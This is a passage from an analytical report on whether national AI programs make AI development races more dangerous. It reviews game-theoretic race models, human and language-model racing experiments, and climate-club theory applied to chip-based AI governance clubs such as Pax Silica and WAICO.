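| Nothing | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Nothing | 5 | 60% | 0% |
| Nothing | 10 | 80% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 2 | 33% | 2.1% |
| Their own capability | 5 | 67% | 0.5% |
| Their own capability | 10 | 82% | 3.8% |
| Every capability | 2 | 42% | 8% |
| Every capability | 5 | 67% | 19% |
| Every capability | 10 | 82% | 33% |

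The exception is narrow. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk falls from 2.1% to 0.5% as the number of teams grows from two to five, but rises to 3.8% with ten. Extra teams also make each team more likely to cut corners. With two teams, a team cuts corners if its capability is below 1.5 out of 6, but with ten, it does so if its capability is below 5.5.

In this model, teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, and publishing everyone's capability often makes them less safe. That would be a problem for governments that want to share test results. But the result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, which gives nearly level teams a strong incentive to cut safety a little further.

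Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption. In their model of two competing states, a higher score improves a state's odds of winning but does not guarantee a win. How much it improves them depends on what they call decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 6, for example, a lead of 0.1 in score gives a state a 65 per cent chance of winning.

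Learning a rival's capability then has two opposite effects. States that find they are far apart take more care, and states that find they are close cut their precautions sharply. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate, with enmity at 0.9, full information is more dangerous than private information (each state knowing only its own capability) when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer when it is below that. Having no information, even about one's own capability, is never worse than having private information.

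The race to build long-range missiles illustrates the danger of private information. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

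A government that oversells its national model is doing something similar to what Khrushchev did, but its exaggeration is much easier to expose because a competitor can download or rent the model and have benchmark results the same day. Competitors can't test a model that its developer has not released.

### Models in which extra players are less reckless

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the effect of adding developers. In this model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that hits every player. The player with the loosest restrictions determines whether that happens.

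A player that is stricter than the loosest one gives up strength without reducing the danger, so all players end up equally reckless. How reckless they are depends only on the player that most wants to win, even if the others care far more about safety.

Adding players makes this common level safer. A small increase in strength does less for a player's chance of winning when it has many rivals. For two equal players, this effect is proportional to (N − 1)/N² = 0.25, where N is the number of players. It drops to 0.16 for five players and 0.09 for ten. The cost of a catastrophe hardly shrinks, because a player suffers it whether or not it would have won. Two competitors are therefore the worst case, as long as players care less about winning than about surviving. (A single developer with no competitors is safer still.)

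The two models give different answers because they rest on different assumptions about who can cause harm. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winning team can cause harm, so a team with many rivals can assume that its carelessness probably won't matter. In Polborn's model, a careless team endangers everyone even if it finishes last. Polborn's assumption fits AI better, because an AI system does not have to be the best in the world to cause an accident.

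But Polborn also assumes that equally unrestricted technologies are equally strong. A Swiss university that dropped every precaution would still not have a model as strong as OpenAI's. The reassuring result about the number of developers also holds only if the newcomer is no keener to win than the existing developers. A government that cared more about winning than anyone else would make all the developers more reckless.

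In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models speed instead of precautions. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe for all labs. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

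| Racing labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% (the maximum allowed) | 14.6 months | 81% |

The row for three labs is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three labs would reproduce them. The model then calculates the results for two labs or four. It assumes that adding labs does not change the total danger at any given speed, so the risk in the table rises only because the labs race harder.

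Gan also tries the more natural assumption that every lab adds a fixed amount of danger. As the number of labs grows beyond three, each one races a little less hard, and so is more careful, because its chance of winning the prize is smaller. In Gan's formula, five labs each race exactly as hard as two would. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because there are more labs where something could go wrong.

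Labs may also share a limited supply of chips and researchers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. They also find that a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances. National programs compete for the same Nvidia chips as other developers, but they buy too few to affect American companies much.

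### Whether a leader can slow down

In most of these models, each developer chooses only once, but real developers can watch each other and adjust. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and other American AI leaders voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down voluntarily.

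Their model has two firms, each of which can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily as research improves. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's AI is below the threshold, but when it is above, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β.

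Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. If the danger is low, both firms race because the gain is worth the risk. If it is high, the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, and both firms can end up advancing together at the speed of safety research. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. The boundaries between these three cases are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

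Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with a danger of 0.9, inside the middle range. The leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races from the start, compared with 0.3396 if it waits and the rival keeps racing after catching up. This difference of only 1.5 per cent is enough to make the leader race. It would wait if it expected the rival to stop after catching up.

In the equilibrium with restraint, the trailing firm runs at full speed until it catches up. This adds no danger, because only the most advanced AI can cause a disaster. A trailing national developer could do the same without making anything worse. The difficulty is that the leader has to give up its lead. Sharing the lead with several firms whose governments have different aims is probably harder than sharing it with one firm whose behaviour the leader can predict, but a two-firm model cannot test this.

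Secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms can develop models internally and delay their release, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. In the middle range of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. In a related model of two firms, *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the danger is high and monitoring is imperfect, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm would stop if the other did but keeps going to see whether the other will stop.

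### Experiments with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online, paired them up in a simple race and analysed the behaviour of 338 of them. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one in five chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points.

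Each unsafe choice increased a player's chance of losing everything, but this risk applied only to the winner. A winner who had chosen the unsafe option every time faced a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of that loss, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. People's appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices either.

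The opponent's previous choice did predict unsafe choices. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 80 per cent higher if the opponent had just done so. Being behind also predicted unsafe choices, but the evidence is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among pairs who had both just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, a result that barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for what players did in the first round, it was not significant (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

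The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The game also left out the worst part of the problem, because unsafe choices could hurt only the player who made them. Still, carelessness could plausibly spread as people copy a careless rival, and a new developer could start this without being near the lead.

The evidence for races with more than two players comes from language models. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play a version of the same game in groups of three, four and five. Two small OpenAI models played 180 races. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model became steadily more or less careful as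 the group grew.

In the basic version of the game, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option more often when it was behind, 33 per cent of the time in last place and 20 per cent in the lead. When the prompt described the company's boss as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, and the model chose the unsafe option 50 per cent of the time in last place and 63 per cent in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect the pattern reversed because a player that keeps choosing the faster, unsafe option tends to end up in front.

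These races reveal little about real companies. Changing the group size also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, so the study cannot isolate the effect of numbers. A model can also play without understanding the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a different model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent. The description of the boss had a far larger effect than the number of players. Across the models tested for this, the rate of unsafe choices was 51 to 98 percentage points higher with the most risk-loving description than with the most cautious one.

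### Developers that trail, or do not want to win

Most of the assumptions that make extra teams so dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model do not hold for national programs. One of them is that every team's capabilities come from the same range, but national programs' developers all trail the frontier. The leader's temptation to cut corners depends on the gap between first and second place, which American and Chinese companies set. A Korean or Indian developer far behind them does not change that gap.

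This holds only while the leaders can see how far behind the others are. Published benchmarks make that fairly easy today. It would get harder if a government secretly trained a model for its security services, because competitors would have to guess how capable it was, and their guesses might be as wrong as the US Air Force's were.

The assumption that there is only one winner also fits AI badly. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that a race needs a finish line, and AI has an obvious one only if the first country to build a sufficiently powerful system can use it to dominate all the others. If it can't, the losers may catch up later, so coming second is bad but not disastrous. In the model, this means lower enmity, which gives everyone less reason to hurry.

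A government that wants a chatbot in its own language, or a backup in case it loses access to American models, has almost no enmity in this sense because it does not need to beat anyone. In the model, a team with no enmity takes full precautions. Real governments may be more competitive than this, since the same minister may promise parents a safe classroom tutor and also promise investors a world-class AI company.

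A national program can also create a race at home. South Korea's three remaining teams finished the August round within two points of each other, they know each other's scores, and only two will survive the next cut. That is close to the race model's most dangerous case, in which rivals are closely matched, information is public and small differences decide the result. Nothing suggests that the Korean teams have skimped on safety, and their AI models are too weak to cause the global disaster in the race model. But a ministry that runs such a contest could easily remove the temptation to skimp by making safety tests part of the score.

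The assumption of equal enmity also fits poorly, because American companies and the American government worry far more about China than about France. The no-information formula still works if every team has the same average enmity towards its rivals and e stands for that average. For example, ten equally capable teams might form two friendly blocs of five, with an enmity of 1 between the blocs and none inside them. Each team is then hostile to five of its nine rivals, so its average enmity is 5/9. With µ = 2, the risk is 64 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if all ten were enemies.

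That is still far worse than the 0 per cent risk with a single team in each bloc. Adding friendly teams raises the risk because each team is then less likely to win and so has less reason to be careful. Friendship between governments helps, but it does not cancel the effect of having more developers if the new ones have a real chance of coming first.

Assuming that only the winner can cause harm makes national programs look safer than they are. In the version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model where the higher score always wins and capabilities are public, the trailing state's safety never exceeds 1 − e, where e is enmity, no matter how far behind the state is. With an enmity of 0.9, the limit is 0.1, or almost no precautions. Such low safety causes no harm in their basic model because the loser never uses its technology.

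In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, both sides become less careful when the loser can also cause harm, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. If neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, each side's safety can be up to 45 per cent lower when the two contribute equally to the danger than when only the winner does.

Extra developers can raise the total risk even if nobody becomes less careful. If each developer independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one accident is about 4 per cent with two developers and 18 per cent with ten. The real increase from national programs is smaller, because their models are weaker and can cause fewer kinds of accident. These programs add little to the risk of deliberate misuse, since criminals can already download better models, but they add more to the risk of accidents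 where a government pushes its own model into hospitals, courts or power grids.

A joint project like the one Leicht outlined would affect the leaders most. If it ranked second, just behind the leader, it would make the leader less careful, as the newcomer at 1.7 did. Buying up smaller developers would not offset this if they had never been close enough to make the leader less careful.

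## Do agreements weaken as the number of parties grows, and can a club prevent it?

Governments could make an AI race less dangerous by agreeing on minimum precautions for every developer. Social scientists have argued since the 1960s that such agreements get harder as groups grow. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson reasoned that a member of a large group receives only a small share of the benefit its own effort creates, so it does less and hopes the others will do more. Large groups also take more work to organise, because three governments have three pairs that need to stay in touch and ten have 45.

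In 1985 the political scientists Kenneth Oye, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane applied similar reasoning to states, which have no government above them to enforce a deal. Two states can enforce a deal themselves, because each can respond to a breach by withdrawing its cooperation. With twenty states, it is harder to tell who broke the rules, and a state that withdraws its cooperation hurts the states that complied as well as the one that didn't. Each state would also rather leave the punishing to others. Oye suggested splitting large negotiations into smaller ones where possible.

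Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, pointed out in the same year that cooperation does not need everyone. It needs only a group large enough that its members gain by cooperating even if all the others free-ride. If three states are enough, it makes little difference whether the world has 20 states or 200, as long as those three control most of the problem. Frontier AI, with its two producer states, looks like a good candidate for this kind of cooperation.

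### Why only three countries sign

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, asked how large a treaty can get when any country is free to leave. In the simplest version of Barrett's model, each country either restrains itself or doesn't. A country that restrains itself gives up c = 1 and provides every country, including itself, a benefit of b = 0.4. No country restrains itself alone, because it would give up 1 and gain only 0.4. If five countries restrain themselves, each gets 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1, so all five are better off than if none did.

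Countries that sign the treaty choose whatever is best for them as a group. With k signatories, one country's restraint brings the group a benefit of 0.4k and a loss of 1, so the signatories restrain themselves only if k is at least three.

| Signatories | Payoff to each signatory | Payoff to a signatory that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (they do nothing) | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
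| 5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

A treaty of three countries is stable because if one left, the other two would no longer find restraint worthwhile, and the country that left would lose its gain of 0.2. A treaty of four is unstable because the remaining three would continue their restraint if one left. The country that left would get the 1.2 benefit of their restraint without restraining itself. The three could threaten to stop if anyone leaves, but nobody would believe them because stopping would hurt them too.

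This calculation does not depend on the total number of countries. Three countries sign whether there are five in the world or twenty, so the share covered falls from 60 per cent to 15 per cent. Meanwhile, the value of full cooperation rises from 1 to 7 per country, so the treaty falls furthest short when a complete one would be most valuable.

Snidal finds that three countries are enough to start cooperating, and Barrett finds that no more than three will stay in a treaty without some extra inducement.

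Changing the numbers can produce a larger treaty, but not a more useful one. If each country's restraint gives every country only 0.15, seven countries sign. Each signatory then gains 0.05, and even full cooperation among twenty would give each country only 2. Treaties with many members may attract them because they achieve little.

The fall from 60 to 15 per cent also depends on the newcomers being as dangerous as the original countries, and their national model programs are not. Suppose that five countries have frontier developers and fifteen have trailing ones. Each frontier country's restraint gives every country a benefit of 0.4, and each trailing country's gives 0.05. Three frontier countries still sign, and they provide 1.2 of the 2.75 in benefits that universal restraint would bring. Coverage therefore falls to 44 per cent rather than 15, and the treaty provides the same benefits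 as before.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, reached a similar result with a more flexible model, in which countries choose how much to cut carbon emissions. Stable treaties again have two or three members, regardless of how many countries exist. Ten identical countries would form five pairs and achieve a fifth of the best possible carbon price. Without a treaty they would achieve a tenth, because each country counts only the damage it suffers itself.

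This reasoning implies that a small country would have less reason than the United States to pay for AI precautions, even if its developer were equally dangerous. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, Nordhaus puts the American share at about $4 and India's at about $2, so a selfish American government would set a higher carbon price than a selfish Indian one. Similarly, a country with 1 per cent of the world economy would bear roughly 1 per cent of the damage from a global AI disaster caused by its own developer.

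### When the least careful actor decides

In Barrett's example, safety is the sum of every country's contributions. Parts of AI safety work this way. Published research on controlling models helps everyone, and if all developers slow down a little, researchers have more time to catch up. But some dangers depend on the least careful actor. If nine developers each guard a dangerous model well but a tenth does not, thieves can copy an equally dangerous model from the tenth.

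Free-riding is less of a problem in this second case. A country that relaxes while everyone else is careful brings the disaster on itself too, so it may prefer to match the others. But it needs to trust all of them, because its precautions are wasted if one country fails. If each of the others is 95 per cent likely to do its part, a country with two partners can be 90 per cent confident that both will. With nine partners, its confidence drops to 63 per cent, and it may decide not to take precautions.

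Smallpox could return from any country that still had it, so rich countries had good reason to help poor ones eradicate it. Similarly, a government worried about the least careful AI developer might do better to send security engineers than to threaten sanctions.

Even when everyone tries, numbers matter. If each of n actors has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

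1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 per cent, the chance is about 3 per cent with three actors and 10 per cent with ten. Over ten years, it rises to 26 per cent with three actors and 63 per cent with ten.

These figures assume that all actors are equally dangerous. When they are not, knowing which developers are joining is more useful than knowing how many. Three frontier developers, each with a 1 per cent annual risk, and seven trailing ones, each with a 0.1 per cent risk, give a total of 3.6 per cent a year, not much more than the three alone. Nine developers at 0.1 per cent each and a single reckless one at 10 per cent give nearly 11 per cent.

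The formula also assumes that accidents are independent, which is doubtful when developers copy one another's methods or build on the same open-weight model. In the extreme case, where ten developers share a single flaw, the chance of any accident is 1 per cent rather than 10 per cent, but all ten have the accident at once. The ten-year figures also leave out the precautions that governments would probably impose after a first serious accident, which would lower everybody's risk.

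### How a climate club works

In Barrett's example, joining a treaty always leaves a country 0.6 worse off, because it gives up 1 and gets back 0.4. Every country would therefore join if the penalty for staying out were above 0.6, whether there are five countries or twenty. Nordhaus's climate club is meant to create such a penalty.

Members of Nordhaus's club agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 a tonne, which each can reach with a tax, tradable permits or a mixture. They charge a uniform tariff of a few per cent on everything they import from non-members. The tariff is meant to make staying out expensive, so it does not need to match the carbon in each product. Other economists had suggested taxing imports according to the carbon emitted in making them, but this misses most emissions. American coal power stations, for instance, emit a great deal, but the United States exports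 less than 1 per cent of its electricity.

Tariffs have an advantage over most sanctions because they can benefit the countries that impose them. When a large economy taxes imports, it pushes down the price foreign sellers receive, and if the tariff isn't too high, it gains more from the lower price than it loses from reduced trade. Members therefore have a selfish reason to carry out a threat of tariffs. If they instead punished a free-rider by emitting more carbon, they would share the damage.

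Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, each either in the club or out, which makes 32,768 possible clubs. A club counts as stable if no region or group of regions could do better by joining or leaving. Each region weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the climate damage it avoids and the tariffs it pays or collects.

If the carbon price were $25 and all other rich countries were already members, joining a club without tariffs would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year more than staying out. With a 4 per cent tariff, the United States would gain $35.5 billion a year inside the club and lose $8.6 billion outside it, making it $44.1 billion a year better off by joining.

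| Target carbon price | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with members changing |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with members changing |

In Nordhaus's model, no region joins the club without a tariff. When he started the model with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty without trade penalties, the group broke up every time.

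The club also fails if it sets the required carbon price too high. Raising the price from $25 to $100 makes membership far more expensive but doesn't make the tariff hurt outsiders any more, so most regions pay the tariff and keep emitting. At medium tariffs, a $100 target produces a lower average carbon price worldwide than a $50 target.

In *Climate Club Futures*, Nordhaus (2021) looked at how a club would develop over several decades and found that ambitious targets need both tariffs and rapid improvement in clean technology. Countries won't make very expensive emissions cuts just to avoid tariffs, and without tariffs they still free-ride even when clean technology is cheap. If the same is true of AI, a government that funds research into cheaper safety methods also makes a future agreement easier to join.

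A club could pay countries to join instead of punishing those that stay out. Nordhaus left such payments out of the model because countries can fight endlessly over how to divide them. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can propose to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. Dutta and Mateen (2025) are more optimistic. In their model, at most three countries join without payments, but half of all countries join if members can pay outsiders. If outsiders can make payments too, every country could join.

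Rewards may also suit an early stage when few countries cooperate. In the simulations of *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, the best policy is to start with rewards and switch to punishment once enough players cooperate.

### Retaliation, trade law and the record

Nordhaus's calculations assume that outsiders do not retaliate. His proposal includes changes to trade law that would forbid retaliation, but a country that refused to join the club might well ignore them. In *Steps Toward International Climate Governance* (Nordhaus, Goldberg and Barrett, 2021), a published discussion, Barrett expects countries to retaliate because the trading system rests on reciprocity. In a smaller case, the United States, China, India and others threatened retaliation when the EU tried to make foreign airlines comply with its climate rules, and the EU suspended the plan.

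Barrett thinks a trade penalty can still work if a country gains less from free-riding than it would lose in a trade war. Even then, the club needs a critical mass, because one or two countries acting alone could start a trade war and lose it. Barrett proposes a treaty that takes effect only after enough countries have joined, so that no country has to impose tariffs before then.

*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) models a club whose outsiders can raise their own tariffs in response. The club survived, but its strength depended on who founded it. With the EU and the United States as founders, it could get every country to accept a carbon price of up to $53 a tonne. With China as a third founder, the limit rose to $89, and the club achieved 68 per cent of the emissions cut that ideal carbon prices would bring. Adding a third founder strengthened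 this agreement because China brought a large market.

Economists disagree on how heavy the penalty has to be. Bourany (2024) calculated that the best club would include every country except Russia, with a carbon tax of $100 and a 50 per cent tariff on outsiders. That tariff is far higher than Nordhaus's few per cent, and it would be much harder to persuade voters to accept it.

A uniform tariff also seems to break existing trade rules, which is why Nordhaus wanted to amend them. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a club meant to comply with current World Trade Organization rules, so governments could start it immediately. Members could choose their own methods as long as they achieved comparable emissions cuts.

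Pinelopi Goldberg, a former chief economist of the World Bank who took part in the discussion with Nordhaus and colleagues, worries that a climate tariff could become another weapon in a trade war. Governments often use tariffs for geopolitical purposes. The tariff would also, she adds, fall hard on countries such as Bangladesh, which emit little. She prefers an agreement among a few large emitters that others can join later without penalty for waiting. Such an agreement would be easier to start, but in Nordhaus's model no country would join it.

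Real climate clubs have achieved little. Most have been forums for discussion, and none has imposed a common tariff on outsiders. The best evidence for trade penalties comes from the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer that restricts trade with non-members in the chemicals it covers. Barrett expected the same restriction to help the protocol limit a group of greenhouse gases that the Kyoto Protocol had failed to control. A penalty on a few products is also closer to what an AI club would use than a tariff on all imports.

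### What an AI club could offer or withhold

An AI club would need something outsiders want and members can withhold without too much harm to themselves. Three candidates are access to markets, frontier models and advanced chips.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed a club based mainly on markets. An international organisation would set standards for how governments oversee AI and certify the countries that meet them, rather than certifying companies or models. The International Civil Aviation Organization similarly audits national aviation authorities instead of inspecting every aircraft. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. Countries might have to adopt both measures to be certified.

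Under this design, a member that keeps trading with an outsider risks its own certificate, which addresses one weakness of ordinary treaties. The design also makes the rules matter to countries that have no AI developer but want to sell software or machinery abroad. But it is hard to decide which goods involve AI. A car part may come from a factory where an AI model planned the shifts, and a customs officer cannot tell that by inspecting the part. As AI spreads through every industry, the import ban comes close to a ban on all trade, and members would hesitate to impose it on a large partner.

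*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that Trager and colleagues suggested regulating models above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. A threshold that low would cover many national programs. For example, a single South Korean team could exceed it several times over with its state-provided chips.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a club based on access to AI chips. An international AI agency would set safety standards and check whether governments enforce them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that pass this check. A country that failed could buy them again once it fixed the problems.

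The agreement would need only a few founders. The companies that control the key steps in making advanced AI chips are mostly in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and many of those steps depend on a single company. By comparison, each item of nuclear equipment that suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers. These five would be a small group in Snidal's sense, with unusually strong control over chips that everyone else wants.

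Belfield would introduce the agreement in four stages:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and sellers record every transfer in a registry. Reports from just six companies would be enough to begin.
2. Every holder becomes responsible for the chips it receives, and inspectors check a random sample.
3. Manufacturers build in security features. One would reveal a chip's location by measuring how long it takes to answer a signal. Another would make the chip slow down or stop unless it keeps receiving an authorisation code.
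4. Members refuse large sales to countries that do not meet the agency's standards.

Belfield cites an estimate that the controlled chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips, so the controls would not affect most buyers, including people buying phones or games consoles.

A member can profit from imposing Nordhaus's tariff, but it loses a customer by joining a chip ban. That loss is small while chips are scarce, because another buyer will take them. In a glut, chipmakers would have a strong reason to lobby for exceptions.

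The club's rules would also be harder to define than Nordhaus's. A carbon price is a single number that is fairly easy to negotiate and check, but AI safety has no equivalent. A compute threshold can define which models the rules cover, but not how carefully a developer has to treat them. Members could argue over every test, and a country refused chips could claim that the inspectors were biased.

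Whether governments would accept a club's rules depends on how burdensome the rules are. For a trailing developer, letting outsiders test a model and reporting accidents would be a small burden compared with losing access to new chips, so Barrett's condition would easily hold and most governments would probably join. An order to stop training a valuable model would be a much larger burden, and governments might prefer the penalty, as with the $100 carbon price.

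The two most important countries would be the hardest to discipline. The United States designs the chips, so it would be hard to cut off its supply. Belfield expects China to stay outside the club because China is hostile to American export controls and the United States fears Chinese espionage. A chip club could therefore impose rules on Indian or Emirati developers while leaving frontier developers to their own governments.

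### How a national model changes the penalty

A threat to cut a country off works only to the extent that the country lacks a good substitute. In Barrett's example, a country loses 0.6 by joining. Suppose that access to frontier models is worth 0.8 to it. If it has no alternative, it loses 0.8 when excluded, so it joins. If it has a domestic model worth 0.3, it loses only 0.5, so it stays out.

But even without a national program, the country may have a substitute, because it can download a Chinese open-weight model. If that model is also worth 0.3, the national model changes nothing. The program weakens the penalty only as far as the domestic model is better than the best free one, and few if any domestic models are at present. The exception is a government that will not use Chinese models for sensitive work.

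Dependence on imported chips restores part of the penalty for staying outside the club. South Korean and Indian developers train on Nvidia chips, so a club that withheld new ones could stop their domestic models from keeping up. In the example, if that reduced the domestic model's value from 0.3 to 0.1, the country would lose 0.7 by being excluded, so it would join.

The speed of the penalty also matters. The June 2026 cut-off took effect within hours, but a country refused new chips keeps the ones it already owns and can go on running its existing models on them for years. Belfield points out that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation soon becomes outdated, but a government facing an election may not care much about a threat to next year's model.

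The authorisation codes in Belfield's third stage would let members disable chips they had already sold, making the penalty almost immediate. They would also give every buyer a reason to look for another supplier. Belfield lists smuggling, methods that need less computing power and domestic chip industries as likely responses to the agreement, and argues that existing export controls already encourage all three. The codes would encourage them more, particularly among governments that started national programs because they feared being cut off.

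Some countries with national programs could answer a club's threat with one of their own. South Korea makes much of the world's advanced memory, Japan supplies equipment and materials for chip factories, and Belfield's agreement needs both to take part. A club can hardly punish a member whose factories it depends on. India and Switzerland have less to bargain with, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia buy many chips but make none. Belfield singles out the two Gulf states as likely to resent the agreement.

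A successful developer can also make a country easier to influence. Mistral and Cohere want customers abroad, so losing certification under the plan proposed by Trager and colleagues would hurt them, and they would complain to their governments. A country with no AI exports has no such sales to lose. National programs therefore weaken the threat to withhold models, but as they grow, the threat to close markets becomes stronger.

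### Two clubs instead of one

Nordhaus's model allows only one club, partly because allowing several would have created too many possible combinations to compute. AI already has two international groupings with different leaders, and neither makes its benefits conditional on safety.

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. The early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Singapore and Israel, and the UAE and India signed in early 2026. The group includes several of the countries that Belfield's agreement would need. But its founding declaration is about trusted suppliers and economic security, and countries can join without testing their models or regulating their developers.

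China's grouping is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO is independent of the United Nations, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. In November, when WAICO had 38 founding members, China became the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

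Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the organization's proposed design with fourteen other AI bodies and agreements. They found that no other established global body combined a focus on development with membership open to any state, regardless of its political values. Western-led groups usually select members with similar values and concentrate on rights and safety. WAICO gives up agreement on values to attract more countries.

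In terms of club theory, WAICO offers its members benefits but requires little in return. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's priorities as training and technology for developing countries, matching suppliers with customers, and supporting the UN's work. The founding agreement also mentions reducing risks and promoting safe AI. But a member would have no particular reason to adopt a burdensome safety rule unless WAICO later made its benefits conditional on doing so.

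Guterres defended broad membership as fair at the launch, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table". This is the opposite of Snidal's approach, but it also has some merit for safety. A small club can write rules quickly, but the countries it excludes may see those rules as an attempt to hold them back and have little desire to comply. A broad organisation could provide safety training to countries that will soon be using powerful models, which is useful if the danger comes from the least careful actor.

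Two rival clubs weaken each other's penalties. If a US-led club refused chips or models to a country with poor oversight, China could supply them, and if China set conditions, the country could turn back to the United States. Each side would be tempted to relax its rules to win the customer. How much the penalties weaken depends mainly on whether Chinese companies can export enough good chips, since their models are already available to everyone.

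If the United States and China agreed on even a few modest conditions, such as testing models before release, other countries would have almost no other suppliers to turn to. A Korean or French model trained on imported chips would not change that. Similarly, in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's analysis of a climate club, China's membership raised the highest workable carbon price by two-thirds. Rivalry between the two largest suppliers is therefore a bigger obstacle to an AI club than the number of smaller developers.

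For now, the governments with national programs are not playing the clubs against each other very openly. South Korea, Japan, India and the UAE have signed up to Pax Silica, and none of them is among the 37 WAICO members that SESEC lists. Saudi Arabia, France, Canada and Switzerland are not on that list either.

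## What does the spread of nuclear weapons teach about more capable states?

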